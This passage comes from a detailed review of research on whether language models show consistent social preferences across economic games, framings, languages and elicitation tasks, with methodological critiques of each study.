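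Ou and colleagues then changed the six-round game so that it could end early, if a die rolled after each round came up six. This cuts the expected length to about four rounds, which still leaves players much to gain from later rounds. But when they told Claude to play selfishly, it sent 20% of its points in the single-round game, 66% in the first round of the original six-round game and 18% in the version with the die.

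The set-up may have contributed to this. The researchers asked each chatbot to play both sides of the game many times in one request, so it was in effect writing a story about two players. All three chatbots are also long out of date.

### From bargaining to cooperation

Within a single task, some models are very consistent. Wang and colleagues had four models divide points with another player 25 times, varying how many points the model had to give up for each point the other player received. They scored the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could explain all of them. GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.999, while human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. However, the models could see their earlier answers, which makes it easier to stay consistent.

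This kind of consistency can come from a habit as well as a preference. DeepSeek-V3 always contributed exactly half of its money in the public goods game. It also chose to open half the boxes in a risk game, where a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and loses everything if one of the opened boxes contains a bomb. Opening half maximises expected earnings in that game, so the choice could reflect either a correct calculation or a tendency to pick the midpoint.

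A tendency to choose middle options would also explain much of what Bin Tareaf found in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026). He had twelve small open-weight models, seven from Alibaba's Qwen series, play against copies of themselves, and compared their averages with published human results.

| Choice | Human benchmark | Models that matched it |
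|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |

Bin Tareaf counted a model's average as a match if it fell within a preset margin, allowing for sampling error. The margin was 10 percentage points for public goods and 5 for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts.

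The eight matches in the opening round are weaker evidence of human-like behavior than they seem. People contribute about half on average in that round, so a model that tends to choose half will match them there but not elsewhere. In the ultimatum game, seven of the twelve models offered between 47% and 51%.

By the last round, the models' contributions no longer matched people's. People contribute less as the game goes on, partly because many of them contribute only if others do. Seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount throughout, and one contributed less.

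A model could miss every human benchmark and still have a stable preference of its own. To look for one, we have to compare a single model's choices across games, as in these three cases from the Qwen3 series:

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Public goods contribution, round 1 to round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% to 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% to 100% | 22% |
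| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% to 0% | 49% |

Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed everything in the public goods game. No fixed weighting of payoffs, with weight b on its own and 1 − b on the other players', is consistent with both choices. In the last round of the public goods game, each point it contributed lowered its own payoff by 0.6 points and raised the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2, so b must be below 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it kept defecting against a partner that also defected. Compared with cooperating, this raised its own payoff by one point and lowered the partner's by four, so b must be above 0.8.

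However, an equality-seeking player could defect in the prisoner's dilemma and still contribute fully to the public good, because it does what it expects the others to do. Qwen3-4B played against copies of itself, so if it predicted defection in the first game and full contributions in the second, it would have been right both times. Its even offer in the ultimatum game is also consistent with seeking equality.

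The other two models' behavior is also less strange than it looks. A weight between 0.5 and 0.6 would lead Qwen3-8B to cooperate and contribute in full, and also to make low offers if it predicted responders would accept them. A weight of about 0.9 would fit Qwen3-32B's behavior if it cooperated to keep its partner cooperating and offered half to avoid a refusal.

A single preference can fit many different results when we are free to choose the beliefs that go with it, so these fits don't show that the models have such preferences. When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points, although the payoffs had not changed.

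### Why a choice fails to carry over

Comparing a model's choices across games or roles can show that a pattern did not carry over, but it rarely shows why. The model may have no stable preference, or it may have one but predict different behavior from its opponents in each setting. It may also be repeating material about a famous game from its training data.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested for recall with two games that call for the same kind of reasoning about what others will do. The beauty contest, in which players typically try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, is famous. The 11–20 game is newer and less well known. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player.

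Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. But in the 11–20 game, seven of the eight models that Gao and colleagues tested mostly chose 19 or 20, while the most common human choice was 17. The models could recite the rules of the beauty contest in 75% to 100% of attempts, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. We would expect this if their success in the beauty contest came from memory.

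The evidence is only suggestive, because the two games differ in more than how well known they are. Some of the models, which date from early 2024, also misread the 11–20 rules and thought the bonus went to whoever asked for one more than the other player, rather than one less.

A model can remember a game and still have a preference about its outcome. In the two examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that Polachek and colleagues print, the model recalls that people often reject ultimatum offers below about 20%, and it settles on 25%. A selfish economist who knew this might also offer 25%. The recalled fact gives the model a belief about the responder, but the model still has to choose which outcome to aim for.

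To separate memory from calculation, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar answer was no longer the best one. In one test, a responder who refused an ultimatum offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a selfish responder should refuse anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold correctly. It was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and the only model trained to reason.

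Bin Tareaf's clearest example of a memorised threshold is Qwen3-32B, which refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. He points out that people tend to refuse offers below about a third. But a player with a weight of b = 0.9 would have the same threshold. For that player, accepting 33 points is worth 0.9 × 33 + 0.1 × 67 = 36.4, slightly more than the 36 it gets from refusing, while accepting 30 is worth 34.

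Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a failure to respond to the situation. But accepting gives the two players 100 points in total, compared with 40 for refusing, so a player trying to maximize their combined points would also accept.

His prisoner's dilemma test provides better evidence of recall. He changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is the textbook move in the ordinary game, because the partner can no longer retaliate, but here it only reduced the model's earnings.

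## The same game described in different ways

When a model chooses differently in two games, the incentives usually differ too, so a single preference may explain both choices. That explanation is much less likely if the model's choice changes when one game is reworded but its payoffs stay the same.

*Payoff-equivalent descriptions* of a game attach the same payoffs to every action. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two such descriptions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In both, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. One version calls the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the other, the player can cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain".

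The dictator game is the clearest test of whether wording changes a model's fairness, because the recipient makes no choice that the model has to predict. In a prisoner's dilemma, friendlier wording might change only what the model expects its partner to do.

### Executives and friends

Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Lorè and Heydari (*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, 2023) that set four two-player games in five contexts. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues compared two of these contexts: a meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off the published charts, without running any models themselves. Each rate covers 300 answers.

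| Game | GPT-3.5: executives, friends | GPT-4: executives, friends | LLaMa-2: executives, friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

(In snowdrift, a selfish player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. In the stag hunt, it does best by doing the same. In prisoner's delight, cooperating pays more whatever the partner does.)

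In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated as an executive and almost always did as a friend. A stable preference for equality could explain both results if GPT-4 expected executives to defect and friends to cooperate. A stable preference for efficiency would require the opposite expectations, because with the payoffs that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues list, cooperating with a defector raises the players' total from 6 to 12, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers it from 12 to 10.

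People also respond to such cues. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people's rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested a community or a market.

*Framing the Game* (2025) reports that Lorè and Heydari found GPT-4 reasoned mainly from the structure of the game. The cooperation rates support this only for executives, where GPT-4's rate rose from 0% to 100% as the payoffs favored cooperation more. Among friends, it cooperated at least about 99% of the time in all four games, so the structure made almost no difference.

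Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also give each model a robustness score. It is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

robustness = 1 − (divergence between the two sets of choices) / log 2

A model scores 1 if it chooses identically in both contexts and 0 if its choices never overlap. The published averages are 0.967 for GPT-3.5, 0.731 for LLaMa-2 and 0.651 for GPT-4. As a precaution, the researchers reduced every score's distance from 1 by 30%. Without that adjustment, GPT-4 would score about 0.50.

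GPT-3.5 has the best score, but it mostly defected even in prisoner's delight, where defecting only cost it money. A model can therefore be robust because its choices depend little on the payoffs.

### Learning a rule and moving it

Comparing only two contexts is a narrow test. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) used 40 descriptions of each game. They tested how well a rule linking payoffs to actions, learned under some descriptions, holds under another. They call this *portability*.

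A prompt can be divided into two parts. The first, x, is everything that affects the payoffs, such as the stake, the roles and the consequences of each action. The second, z, is everything else, such as whether the proposer is called "Employee 47" or "Player A".

Suppose an evaluator cares only about x, and each x has exactly one best strategy, which may be a single action or a particular mix of actions. A model aligned with this evaluator always uses that strategy, so it must behave identically in two prompts with the same x. If a model behaves differently in two such prompts, at least one of its behaviours is not what the evaluator wants.

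The argument depends on there being only one best split. An evaluator who wants the largest total payoff is indifferent between all splits in the dictator game, so a model could give $50 under one description and $10 under another, and either choice would fully satisfy that evaluator. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Portability doesn't establish alignment either, since a model that kept every dollar under every description would be perfectly portable.

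The experiment covers seven one-shot tasks. Four are about sharing money: the dictator game, the ultimatum game (as proposer), the trust game (as investor) and the public goods game. The others are the beauty contest, a choice between two lotteries, and two-player games with two options and random payoffs. ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the descriptions. In one version of the dictator game, for example, the money is a surprise bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project. The stakes also varied, from $250 to $2,000 in the dictator game.

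For each test, Dong and colleagues picked a set of source descriptions and a separate target description. They fitted one linear regression to answers from the sources, predicting the model's choice from x alone, and another to 70% of the answers from the target. Then they used both to predict the other 30%. If wording makes no difference, the two sets of predictions should be nearly the same.

The predictions were compared using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. Here, each distribution describes how often each pair of predicted and actual choices occurs.

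For example, suppose a dictator game has ten test answers, each with a different gift, and the predictions are sorted into those below $300 and those of $300 or more. The target regression puts nine of the ten on the correct side. The source regression makes the same mistake and four others. The two disagree in four of the ten cases, so the distance is 0.4. An evaluator who awards a point for each correct prediction would give them averages of 0.9 and 0.5, which also differ by 0.4. No scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1 could produce a larger difference, because the two regressions make the same prediction in the other six cases. The distance is therefore a worst-case bound on how much an evaluator's average score could change.

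Here are the results, averaged over GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1:

| Task | Mean distance | Change when models reasoned step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Two-option games | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Public goods | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | 0.525 | +0.012 |
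| Trust | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The mean distance over all seven tasks is 0.349, and the four tasks about sharing have the highest distances. The dictator result is especially interesting because a dictator's expectations can't explain it. The models are small or old, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### How large the effect is

A distance of 0.349 is an upper limit on how far an evaluator's average score could move, not the share of choices that changed. The typical effect could be much smaller.

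Fitting a straight line cannot by itself create a gap between descriptions, even if the line is too crude a summary of how a model chooses. If choices depend only on x, and the stakes come from the same range, the best-fitting line is the same under every description, however badly it fits. When Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four more flexible predictors, the mean distance rose to between 0.372 and 0.611.

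Limited samples are a more serious problem. Two regressions fitted to different batches of answers will differ slightly even if the wording has no effect, and this measure can turn these small differences into large distances.

Dong and colleagues sort the predictions into 20 bins of roughly equal size. Suppose a model gives away about half its money as dictator, so that the predicted gifts run evenly from $125 to $1,000. Each bin is then about $44 wide, so if one regression always predicts $22 more than the other, about half of its predictions fall into a different bin. If few of the actual gifts are the same, the distance is about 0.5, close to the published figure for the dictator game. But if the actual gifts typically differ from the rule by $100, an extra bias of $22 makes the typical error only about 2% larger.

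Dong and colleagues' second measure suggests that the real differences are often this small. On average, the source regression's errors were about 3% larger than the target regression's when models answered directly, and 1% larger when they reasoned first. Even in the ultimatum game, the worst case, the gap was under 4%. A rule learned under other descriptions therefore predicted choices almost as well as one learned under the target description.

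The results from the flexible predictors do not show how much of the distance is noise. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave the highest distance, 0.611, but its errors grew by only about 2%. Flexible predictors tend to fit more of the noise in a sample, which could increase the distance. Splitting the answers from a single description into two batches and measuring the distance between rules fitted to each would test this directly, but Dong and colleagues do not report doing so.

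The number of possible answers may also distort comparisons between tasks. When two regressions disagree about several identical answers, the disagreements can cancel out, but they count in full if every answer is different. A lottery choice has two possible answers, while a dictator with $2,000 can give any whole number of dollars. This may explain some of the gap between 0.052 and 0.525. By the error measure, the two-option games were almost as sensitive to wording as the trust game, although their distance was less than half the trust game's.

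Still, the wording did affect the models' choices, though the average effect was modest. Dong and colleagues tested whether knowing the description helped to predict new answers, which it would not do if the differences were only sampling noise. Knowing the description raised the share of variation they could explain by 7.6 percentage points when models answered directly and by 3.4 points when they reasoned first.

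### What counts as irrelevant

The claim about aligned models applies to an evaluator who cares only about payoffs. For many people, fairness also depends on who earned the money and how the players know each other. Dong and colleagues put both of these in z.

In the paper's basic ultimatum game, the responder is an anonymous participant. In the rewritten versions printed in the paper, the responder is a collaborator, and the money is a research grant or the advance for a co-authored book. A co-author has a claim to the advance that a stranger does not. Similarly, a dictator who believes that people deserve what they earn might keep more of a performance bonus than of leftover project funds, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

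Some descriptions also involve people outside the game. In one two-option game, option A means that a café keeps its prices high, while in another it means that an airline offers more capacity. The players' payoffs follow the same rules in both, but customers would presumably want the airline to choose A and the café to choose B.

Dong and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the other player the same across the rewritten versions of a game. For instance, the dictator always gives to "Recipient #27", and none of the printed examples mentions a charity. A fair agent might reasonably give more to a charity, and it would be strange to count that against it.

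An evaluator who cares whether people deserve the money can move its source from z to x, so that the descriptions are no longer equivalent and giving different amounts is no longer a fault. The results are therefore evidence against a preference about payoffs alone, but they could still be consistent with a richer one. Researchers could test for a richer preference by predicting which descriptions should raise a model's gifts, then checking whether the same descriptions raise its offers in other games.

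Changing only the numbers avoids much of this dispute. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties as payoffs. They multiplied every penalty by the same constant, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 across versions of the game, and kept the story, the roles and the relationship between the players the same. A player that always picks the best option under a fixed weighting of the payoffs would make the same choices at every scale.

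All five models changed how often they cooperated when the size of the stakes changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest, with a cooperation rate that varied by 8 percentage points across the scales. Grok 4.20's varied by 64 points, from 27% to 91%, and it mostly defected when the penalties were tiny. People respond to the stakes too, but Han and colleagues note that the human effects are usually modest and tend to run in one direction within a game.

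Han and colleagues also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated *more* if told they were selfish. No familiar idea of fairness would produce this. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers, but their experiment can't identify the cause.

### Does reasoning make choices more stable?

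Reasoning might help a model respond to the payoffs rather than the story. When Dong and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, the mean distance fell from 0.373 to 0.326.

Most of that improvement came from the two-option games. In the four sharing tasks, the changes almost cancelled out, because the distance fell in the public goods and trust games but rose in the other two. GPT-4.1-nano's distance in the ultimatum game rose by 0.206.

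Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify ideas about fairness that depend on the story. About 89% of the reasoning in the ultimatum game used fairness language, but so did 96% of the reasoning in the public goods game, where the distance fell. Amplification therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, and its distances were low: 0.049 for lotteries, 0.129 for the beauty contest and 0.049 for the two-option games. It beat the other models in the beauty contest and came close to the best of them in the other two tasks. However, they tested it only on these three tasks, none of which is about sharing money.

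Other experiments suggest that reasoning models are stable when they have a clear rule to apply. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories had no significant effect on the rule-based decisions of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini, though the margins of error were around 10 percentage points either way.

Results from repeated games, where the best choice depends on the partner, are less reassuring. *SODE* (2026) added a reminder about the long run to a repeated game without changing its payoffs. The reminder changed how a reasoning model responded to different kinds of opponent, but had little systematic effect on a model without reasoning training. The reasoning models had often based their choices on the payoffs of a single turn, so the reminder may have corrected a mistake.

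*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compares a public goods game with the same game retold as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens in both versions. Among agents running OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, the share of free riders fell from 69% to 46% in the community project version. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviour, since o1-mini still contributed far less than Llama. But the story clearly affected o1-mini more than Llama.

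### More models and more languages

The effect of wording extends beyond a few small models. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B.

One description says that choosing A guarantees survival. The other says that if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. B's share of answers rose from 4.3% under the first description to 68.8% under the second. Every Claude model that gave a valid answer chose A under the first and B under the second.

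The vote is about life and death rather than money, and readers of the second description have to work out for themselves that A is always safe. Some models may have missed that, in which case the wording changed their understanding of the vote rather than their preference.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found a smaller effect from a smaller change in presentation. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories made 14 models choose the self-interested equilibrium more often, by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the best outcome for the group less often, by 10.6 points.

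Translation is another way to reword a game. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, had four models play two repeated games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese: a prisoner's dilemma and the "battle of the sexes", in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They measured inconsistency across languages as follows:

inconsistency = average over conditions of (variance across languages of the mean result) / Z

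Each condition combines a pairing of personalities (cooperative or selfish) with whether the players know how many rounds there will be. Z is the highest value any model reached, so the least consistent model always scores 1, even if no model varies much. The score can therefore rank models but cannot show whether a model is consistent enough to rely on.

Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages, while Llama 3.1 405B was fairly stable. Buscemi and colleagues also retold the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and described the consequences in words instead of numbers. Cooperation remained high, but the models recognised the game when asked, so the result could reflect either a stable preference or a memory of the original game.

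Han and colleagues reused the prompts and found a flaw in the comparison between languages. The Arabic and Chinese prompts for the prisoner's dilemma list penalties but contain an instruction to maximise reward. A model that took this literally might try to get the largest number, which is the worst penalty. Some of the inconsistency that Buscemi and colleagues measured may therefore come from contradictory instructions rather than the language.

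## Predicting choices in one game from preferences measured in another

The most direct way to test whether a preference generalises is to estimate it from one set of choices, fix it, and check whether it predicts choices in a game not used for the estimate. This prevents researchers from deciding what beliefs to attribute to a model after seeing its choices.

### Estimates of inequality aversion

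Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, set out to estimate inequality aversion in nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and LLaMa 2. The models are obsolete, but the researchers took the useful precaution of first testing whether each model could work out how much each player would receive from an offer. Six of the nine passed this competence test, which required correct answers more than 80% of the time.

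The researchers then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters to the choices of only those six models in the ultimatum game. The models generally had a higher β (aversion to being ahead) and a lower α (aversion to being behind) than people. But β was estimated from the models' offers as proposer, so it may partly reflect an effort to avoid rejection.

LLaMa 2 13B passed the competence test but then rejected every offer, including an even split. The model was probably confused, since a dislike of being behind can't explain rejecting an even split. The formula has no term for confusion, so the rejections produced an envy parameter (α) too large to fit on the chart.

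Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied ten newer open-weight models. Most divided a fixed sum almost evenly, and the fitted inequality aversion was stronger than is usual in people. But the models became more self-interested when the researchers disguised the task's economic context. In a simulated job search, where a model accepts or rejects a series of offers, fitted preferences explained the models' choices less consistently.

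Even a stable habit of splitting evenly would not establish a strong dislike of inequality. For a player who is ahead, Fehr and Schmidt's formula can be rearranged:

own payoff − β × (own payoff − partner's payoff) = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff

β is therefore also the weight that the player puts on the partner's money. For a dictator who values both payoffs equally, the slightest taste for equality is enough to tip the choice to $50. Because the formula has no separate term for caring about the other player, it attributes the whole gift to inequality aversion. Only choices in which the player is behind can separate the two motives.

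### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, address both problems. Their utility function has a separate term for each motive:

utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × (gap between payoffs) + e × environmental outcome

The material weight m, the absolute value of the inequality weight q, and the environmental weight e add up to 1. A negative q means the player likes inequality. The partner's share, a, is the fraction of the material weight placed on the other player's money. If q and e are zero, the function is the same as the weight-b function from the chatbot comparisons, with a = 1 − b.

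Five more parameters describe how a player turns these values into choices. One sets how reliably it picks the option it values most, and another reduces the value of future rewards. The third is the chance that it considers only the current round. The fourth makes it more or less likely to repeat its previous choice, and the last is a lapse rate, the chance that it picks at random. With 11 options to choose from, they combine as follows:

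chance of an option = (1 − lapse rate) × (chance from a mix of far-sighted and short-sighted play) + lapse rate / 11

Without these parameters, mistakes can look like preferences. Suppose each token a player contributes to a public good costs it 0.3 tokens and gives its partner 0.9. In a single round, a selfish player would contribute nothing, but if it chose at random in a fifth of its decisions, it would contribute one token out of ten on average. A researcher who assumed every choice was deliberate would wrongly conclude that the player was slightly generous.

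Short-sightedness can mislead in the other direction. Suppose there are two rounds, and the partner copies in the second whatever the player did in the first. Each token contributed in the first round costs the player 0.3 immediately and brings back 0.9 later, so a selfish player who plans ahead contributes everything in that round, while one who considers only the current round contributes nothing. A researcher who assumed perfect planning would have to explain the short-sighted player's choice by some motive other than self-interest.

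Abels and colleagues found that the extra parameters improved predictions. On scenarios they had left out of the fitting, their model did better than a version that fitted preferences but assumed full planning and nearly perfect choice. They caution that this doesn't prove they have separated preferences from errors correctly, since different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

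### Three dilemmas and fifteen simpler tasks

Abels and colleagues ran the experiment on Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three two-player games lasting one to five rounds. In every round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that benefited the partner at the contributor's expense. In the collective-risk dilemma, players contributed to reach a joint threshold, below which they might lose some or all of the tokens they had kept that round. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number was the effort a player put into extracting from a shared stock, which could collapse if the players took too much.

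Each game also had an environmental outcome, which the researchers reported to the players but never converted into tokens. In some public goods scenarios, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment.

The partner was a script that followed a rule stated in the prompt, such as always choosing 5 or copying the model's last move. This is a major advantage over the game comparisons described earlier, because a strange choice can no longer be explained by an unusual belief about the partner.

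Abels and colleagues compared these games with 15 elicitation tasks, simple choices designed to isolate one preference, with no strategic opponent. In some, the model chose between ways of dividing tokens with a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and sending them to an environmental charity. Because they fitted the same utility function to choices in the games and the tasks, they could compare the weights directly.

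Each model played once as a control, with no instructions about what to value, and again with each of 24 personas. One persona cared only about the environment, for example, while another wanted the largest possible gap between the players. Every persona had a definite target for the weights except one, which was told that it had no reason to care about any of the outcomes.

### What the simple tasks failed to predict

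In the control condition, all three models had a partner's share of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks, meaning they valued the recipient's tokens about as much as their own. The partner's share was close to zero in all three dilemmas. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games, while the weight on inequality was close to zero everywhere.

This difference is large in practice. In the public goods example above, a player should contribute everything if the partner's share is above 0.25 and nothing if it is below. The estimates from the elicitation tasks therefore predict a full contribution, while those from the games predict none.

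To check that the gap affected behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the elicitation weights to predict choices in the final round of each game. Every model earned more for itself in every game than those weights predicted, and the difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Trouble with planning over several rounds cannot explain these results, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

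Perhaps one set of tasks is simply bad at detecting preferences. The personas help to check this, because their intended preferences are known. Here are the average estimates for personas with extreme targets:

| Intended preference | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Partner's share of 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Material weight of 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
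| Environmental weight of 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |
| Environmental weight of 1 | 0.879 (public goods), 0.985 (collective risk), 0.423 (common pool) | 0.945 |

Both methods distinguished a selfish persona from an altruistic one, so the fall in the partner's share from 0.5 to nearly zero is unlikely to be a measurement failure.

The environmental result is harder to interpret. The common-pool game measured less than half of the intended weight in personas that cared only about the environment, so a weight near zero in that game is weak evidence of indifference. But the public goods game measured most of the intended weight, and Muse and Qwen still had environmental weights near zero there in the control condition.

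The instructions for personas with an environmental target of zero never mentioned the environment, but the models still gave it a weight of 0.209 in the elicitation tasks. They seem to have put some weight on the environment by default when a charity was one of the options, but almost none in the games.

### What carried over between dilemmas

To test transfer, Abels and colleagues used all the parameters fitted in one dilemma, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with a benchmark player that has the persona's intended preferences and plays almost perfectly.

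| Fitted in | Used to predict | Accuracy compared with the benchmark | Calibration compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collective risk | Higher for all three models | Better |
| Common pool | Collective risk | Higher for all three models | Better |
| Collective risk | Public goods | Higher for all three models | Better |
| Common pool | Public goods | Higher for Gemma and Qwen, slightly lower for Muse | Not better |
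| Public goods | Common pool | Higher for Gemma and Muse, slightly lower for Qwen | Better |
| Collective risk | Common pool | Higher for Gemma and Muse, slightly lower for Qwen | Better |

Accuracy is how often the model chose the option rated most likely. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Predictions were generally best for Gemma and worst for Muse. Preferences measured in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in both other games.

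These results show that something carries over between games, but the benchmark is easy to beat on some measures. One is log loss, which penalises a prediction more the less probability it gave to the actual choice. Abels and colleagues set the precision of their benchmark, the optimal player, at 10,000. If a purely selfish persona picks an option that earns it one token less than the best one, the optimal player incurs a penalty of about 1,000, whereas guessing at random among 11 options incurs a penalty of 2.4. One such miss in 400 decisions would therefore make the optimal player score worse than random guessing. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the large advantage in log loss mainly reflects how certain the benchmark's predictions are.

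Accuracy is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how confident the benchmark is. But the researchers transferred the error parameters together with the preferences, so a gain in accuracy could come from knowing that a model plans badly or repeats itself. To find out how much the preferences contribute, they would need to transfer the preferences and the error parameters separately.

A bigger problem is that the transfer scores are averages over the 23 personas with definite targets, and each persona had the same instructions in every game. If a model told to care only about the environment does so in two games, it has followed the same instruction twice. That is useful to anyone who wants a model to represent a client's priorities, but it is only weak evidence of what the model prefers when it isn't told what to care about.

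Some evidence suggests consistency beyond the instructions. When a persona's inequality weight differed from its target in one game, it tended to differ in a similar way in others. This might be a real tendency of the models, or the instructions might not have conveyed the exact target weights, since they described the personas' priorities only in words.

The control condition is the best evidence of the models' own preferences. The models were consistently selfish in it, with the partner's share near zero in all three dilemmas.

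### Why the dilemmas agree with each other

One possible reason is that the dilemmas are similar. In all three, the model is told the partner's rule and picks a number from 0 to 10, and the choice is described as a matter of community contribution or effort. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they did not test whether the estimates would hold under the kind of rewording that changed models' choices in other experiments.

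In the elicitation tasks, the environmental option sends tokens to a charity, while in the games it changes a score in experimental units. A model could reasonably value the charity more. The recipient in an elicitation task is also passive, while the partner in a dilemma makes choices that affect the model. Someone who shares with a bystander but competes with a rival is not necessarily inconsistent, but this utility function would give that person two different weights.

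Alternatively, the models may give the answer that looks best. Cook and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may push models towards fair-seeming choices at the expense of their own payoff. The generous option is obvious when the task is to divide tokens, but less obvious when it depends on a formula for returns, thresholds and future stock. If this explanation is right, rewriting the dilemmas to make the generous option obvious should make the models more generous.

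I think predictions most likely worked between dilemmas because the dilemmas share a format, but any of these causes could explain the gap with the elicitation tasks. A next experiment could present an elicitation task as a one-round game, with the same wording and 0-to-10 scale, and test which set of weights predicts the answers.

### What models say they prefer

Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its choices in an elicitation task, or they can ask it directly what it values. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, distinguish a model's stated preferences, which are the principles it gives in response to general questions, from its revealed preferences, which are the patterns in its decisions in concrete scenarios. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), they found that the two diverged substantially.

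In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in medical diagnosis. They asked models to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and separately asked how likely the illness was. From these answers, they estimated how heavily each model weighed the harm of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the models to state these weights themselves. The table shows how many of each model's decisions matched each set of weights.

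| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly, but the comparison favors the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues estimated those from the models' decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in certain settings, so a rule that always predicted deferral would have done well there without assuming anything about preferences.

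Yamin and colleagues ran a harder test by telling the models the true probability of illness. If a model's preferences were fixed, its fitted costs should have predicted how much this information would improve its decisions. But the predicted and actual improvements had a weak negative correlation (−0.26). When the researchers fitted the costs again to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Giving the models the probability apparently changed how they weighed the outcomes as well as what they believed.

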